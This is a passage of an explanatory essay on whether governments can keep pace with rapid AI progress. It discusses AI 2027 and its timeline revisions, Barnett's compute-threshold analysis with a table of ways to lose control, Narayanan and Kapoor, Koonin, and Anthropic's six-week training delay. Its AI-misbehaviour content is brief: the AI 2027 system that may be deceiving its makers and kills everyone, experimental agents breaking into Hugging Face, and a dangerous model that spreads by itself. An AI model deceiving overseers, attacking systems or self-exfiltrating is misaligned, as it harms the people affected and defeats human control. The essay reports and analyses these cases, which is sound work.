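They think something like this is more likely than not if companies keep expanding AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit does roughly ten times as much work as a year earlier, so total AI work grows about 25-fold a year. AI still does less research than people do, but once it does as much, total research effort would start to grow nearly as fast as AI work.

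Making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. That figure allows for discoveries becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, which multiplies it about ten million times in a decade.

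The weakest step in the argument is from thinking to technology, because drug trials and physics experiments take time however clever the researchers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, but that number is a guess. If some experiments can't go faster, no amount of extra thinking will make up for it. Medicine regulators might then keep up quite well, but AI regulators would have a harder time because AI research is mostly software and depends less on slow physical experiments.

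MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that institutions could no longer learn by trial and error over a human lifetime. Most of the workable rules in the historical cases developed roughly that way. Congress took 14 years to replace its weak steamboat law, and at ten times the usual pace, 140 years' worth of technical change would have happened in that time.

### The race in *AI 2027*

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its own programming early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. A Chinese competitor is months behind. In October, the public learns from a leak how far things have gone, and a small committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to stop using a system that may be deceiving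 its makers. In one ending they keep using it and AI kills everyone by mid-2030, while in the other they slow down in time to prevent this. Legislatures have little influence on either ending.

The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to program by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 per cent. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,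 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

The November revision relies heavily on one estimate. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If the overall speed-up were 1.3-fold, the same calculation would attribute a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold to AI.

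Nobody could plan legislation around a forecast that moves by several years within twelve months. Still, people inside the companies also report an acceleration. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed in July, warns that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing the whole field and asks the American government to help develop them. AI companies' interest in having their products seen as powerful is a less convincing explanation for these statements, since Amodei and the employees were asking for limits.

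The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, now wants governments to use such limits to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (not Matthew Barnett, who argued against an indefinite pause) examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI, leaving aside whether they should. He bases his analysis on a proposed international agreement that would set a training compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, and make training above it illegal. Governments would move most AI chips into monitored data centres, track new ones from the factory, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let rival countries verify all of this.

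Barnett describes fifteen ways to lose that option, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Monitoring stops being reliable | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones | |
| The training threshold | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training |
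| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one; its files become public; it spreads by itself |
| Politics | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, but they fit the historical cases fairly well. Governments changed course on nuclear licensing and broadband after years of apparent deadlock, whereas the American government never managed to withdraw encryption code once people had copied it. The pathways also make each other worse. If algorithms improve, every chip inspectors have missed becomes more useful to somebody training a forbidden model. Companies and governments might find ways to evade the monitoring, too.

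Barnett doubts anyone would notice the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers cannot be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to take fairly cheap steps now. They would record where chips are, keep chip production in a few places, develop ways to tell training from ordinary use, make companies report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with China.

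None of this would stop AI development, but it would affect who has power over it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want the essential parts of the chip industry distributed across democratic countries, so that no government or company can seize too much power. Barnett would rather keep chip production concentrated because inspectors can watch a few factories more easily than many. A country that controlled those few factories would have great influence over everyone else's AI, including during disputes unrelated to safety.

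### Why training is easier to restrict than use

According to Barnett, a company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but a small cluster with a few chips can run the finished model. The files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that restricts training therefore has to watch a modest number of very large sites, but to restrict use it would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

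Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either, because its owner could not prove that no copies remained. Ordinary training creates many copies on different chips, and developers save more as it runs. A rival government could reasonably suspect that somebody had kept one. If the model could do AI research, people with a hidden copy could use it to find better algorithms, which would also weaken the limits on training.

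Limits on training should also meet less public resistance, because under the agreement Barnett describes, people could keep using the models they already have. They would lose only future improvements, which they might not miss much.

This advantage depends on how companies build AI today. Some recent models become more capable when they spend longer reasoning about a problem. If a model became dangerous only when it ran for a very long time, a threshold based on training would miss it. But running it that long might need a large data centre, which inspectors could still find.

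### How long a threshold would last

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Suppose the law permits a certain amount of training compute and a dangerous model currently needs *R* times as much. If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years the dangerous model needs only *R*/*g*^*t* times the permitted amount. The threshold fails when that ratio falls to one, which happens after

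*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

Barnett cites estimates of *g* that run from 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Years until failure if *R* = 100 | Years until failure if *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Making the limit ten times stricter gains about two years if progress is slow and less than seven months if it is fast.

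The European Union proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will apply in December 2027, six years and eight months later. In that time, efficiency would improve about 1,500-fold at the slowest rate in the table. If a legislature worked at this speed and chose a threshold with a hundredfold margin at the start, the threshold would fail more than two years before it applied.

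The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the delay came from missing technical standards for uses such as hiring. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are a closer parallel to a compute threshold, and they began to apply after four years and four months, which is still slightly longer than 4.2 years. But the act lets the Commission adjust the act's compute threshold without a new law, and an official with that power can act much faster than a parliament.

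A statute could also lower the threshold automatically. If the threshold fell to a third of its level every year, it would keep up indefinitely with efficiency that tripled annually. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the same schedule would make a hundredfold margin last 3.8 years instead of two. Eventually, though, the limit would cover harmless models and computers too small and numerous for anyone to inspect.

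The calculation assumes that *g* is constant and that only training compute makes a model dangerous. It also depends on *R*, which nobody knows. The true margin might be ten or ten million, and a regulator who guessed wrong might find out only after somebody had trained a dangerous model. The formula also leaves out Barnett's restrictions on research. If those cut the yearly gain to twofold, a hundredfold margin would last 6.6 years. A ban on large training runs might slow the gains by itself, since researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale.

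A threshold could fail in this way without anyone repealing it. Companies would have little reason to campaign against a limit that no longer affected the models they wanted to build. The law might then look like a regulatory settlement for years after it had stopped restricting what companies built.

### Does AI spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea that AI will outpace society in this way. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. Narayanan's slides of the same title distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and spreading those products through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A model that passes an exam is still far from a product that a law firm can rely on. Narayanan told Tim O'Reilly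 that adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits and organisations find new business models, which has little to do with how quickly the technology improves.

He noted in 2025 that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only about an hour per working week, so the effect on productivity was a fraction of a percentage point. If transformation needs deep adoption, regulators have years to watch, correct mistakes and write rules for each industry.

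That picture probably still fits many of the uses that governments regulate. A hospital has to buy a diagnostic system, test it, train its staff and decide who is liable for errors. The EU's delay in applying its duties for high-risk systems may therefore do less harm than one might expect from the pace of new models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory fits programming much less well. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Those companies can use a new model internally as soon as they have trained it, without having to persuade customers. The slow stage in the theory is therefore very short in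 the one industry where faster adoption also speeds up the technology.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a different kind of problem for the theory. OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody outside OpenAI had adopted them. Slow adoption limits how fast AI can replace workers or change schools, but it does not limit accidents during testing or what a small group could do with a dangerous model.

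To address such risks, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for example with better computer security, than try to control who can build powerful AI. Better defences might well have helped Hugging Face notice the intruders sooner. But hospitals and local governments would have to adopt those defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say such organisations change slowly. Their theory is more convincing about employment and ordinary consumer protection than about security.

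### Koonin's three obstacles

Even if the argument from speed is right, limits on AI development may not be possible. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) separates rules on development from rules on use. He thinks governments can regulate how banks, employers and hospitals use AI within their borders, and notes that they have already begun. But he sees three obstacles to regulating the development of more capable models.

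The first obstacle is verification. AI chips, unlike enriched uranium, are ordinary commercial goods, and Koonin writes that no outsider could tell whether rented computers were training a 70-billion-parameter model or running a weather forecast. The second is self-interest. Countries tend to abandon agreements once compliance becomes expensive, as many did with their climate targets, and AI also promises military advantages. Democracies would probably obey a treaty openly while closed states cheated in secret. Finally, too many people benefit from AI. Opponents of a limit would include doctors, farmers and teachers as well as technology companies, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them for long.

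Koonin overstates his case on verification. A 70-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, supplied by a handful of factories. Inspectors could find these data centres but would have more trouble establishing what goes on inside them, since the tools for monitoring chips are still mostly prototypes. Barnett and Koonin may each be right at different times. A limit on training is at least conceivable while dangerous models need enormous data centres, but each improvement in efficiency brings the world closer to the one Koonin describes.

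Koonin considers the use of AI the easier thing to regulate and Barnett considers it the harder, but they mean different things by regulating use. Koonin means overseeing known organisations that have a reputation and a licence to lose, such as a bank, which a regulator can ask how it decides on loans. Barnett means stopping everyone, including people in hiding, from running a copied model even once. Successfully regulating banks would not prevent that.

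The argument from self-interest is harder to answer. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But AI has no obvious equivalent of the mutual vulnerability that made those treaties acceptable. Barnett thinks leaders might accept inspections if they came to fear a catastrophe themselves. That is possible, but they might become convinced too late to act.

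Koonin compares limiting development to giving up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug discovery. An agreement that left existing models in use would sacrifice less than that, but it would still give up treatments that more capable models might have found, and patients' groups would point this out.

Koonin would settle for transparency, accountability and stronger defences, and would keep the United States at the frontier of AI. In a companion paper for the same institution, Niall Ferguson calls instead for arms control with China.

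### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had, on its own, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he wants the industry to slow down, but that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions.

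*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". He explained that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median effect at two to three days, though he suspects the model slightly underestimates it. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms with their existing models during the delay, and the next training run will benefit from what they find.

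The six weeks can also be judged by whether they improve security. Anthropic wants protections in place before the new model's files exist, and Barnett considers the escape of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Preventing one theft would make the six weeks worthwhile, even if they delayed nothing.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones if companies applied them throughout the period of rapid progress.

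| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they explain why a short wait can matter more than a longer pause in training. The wait applies to every new model and interrupts its use in building the next one.

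Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the offer pitiful. After Amodei's September essay, he compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who is going 90 kilometres an hour and proposes to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85 to reflect how small he considers the offered slowdown.

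Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model whose safety measures have not kept up with its abilities. Lifland supports this, but thinks officials would face constant disputes over how dangerous a model is. He would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would not require agreement on the danger first.

Their larger disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right about how long the research will take, and Koonin is right that such agreements do not hold, governments have no obvious way to secure enough time for it.
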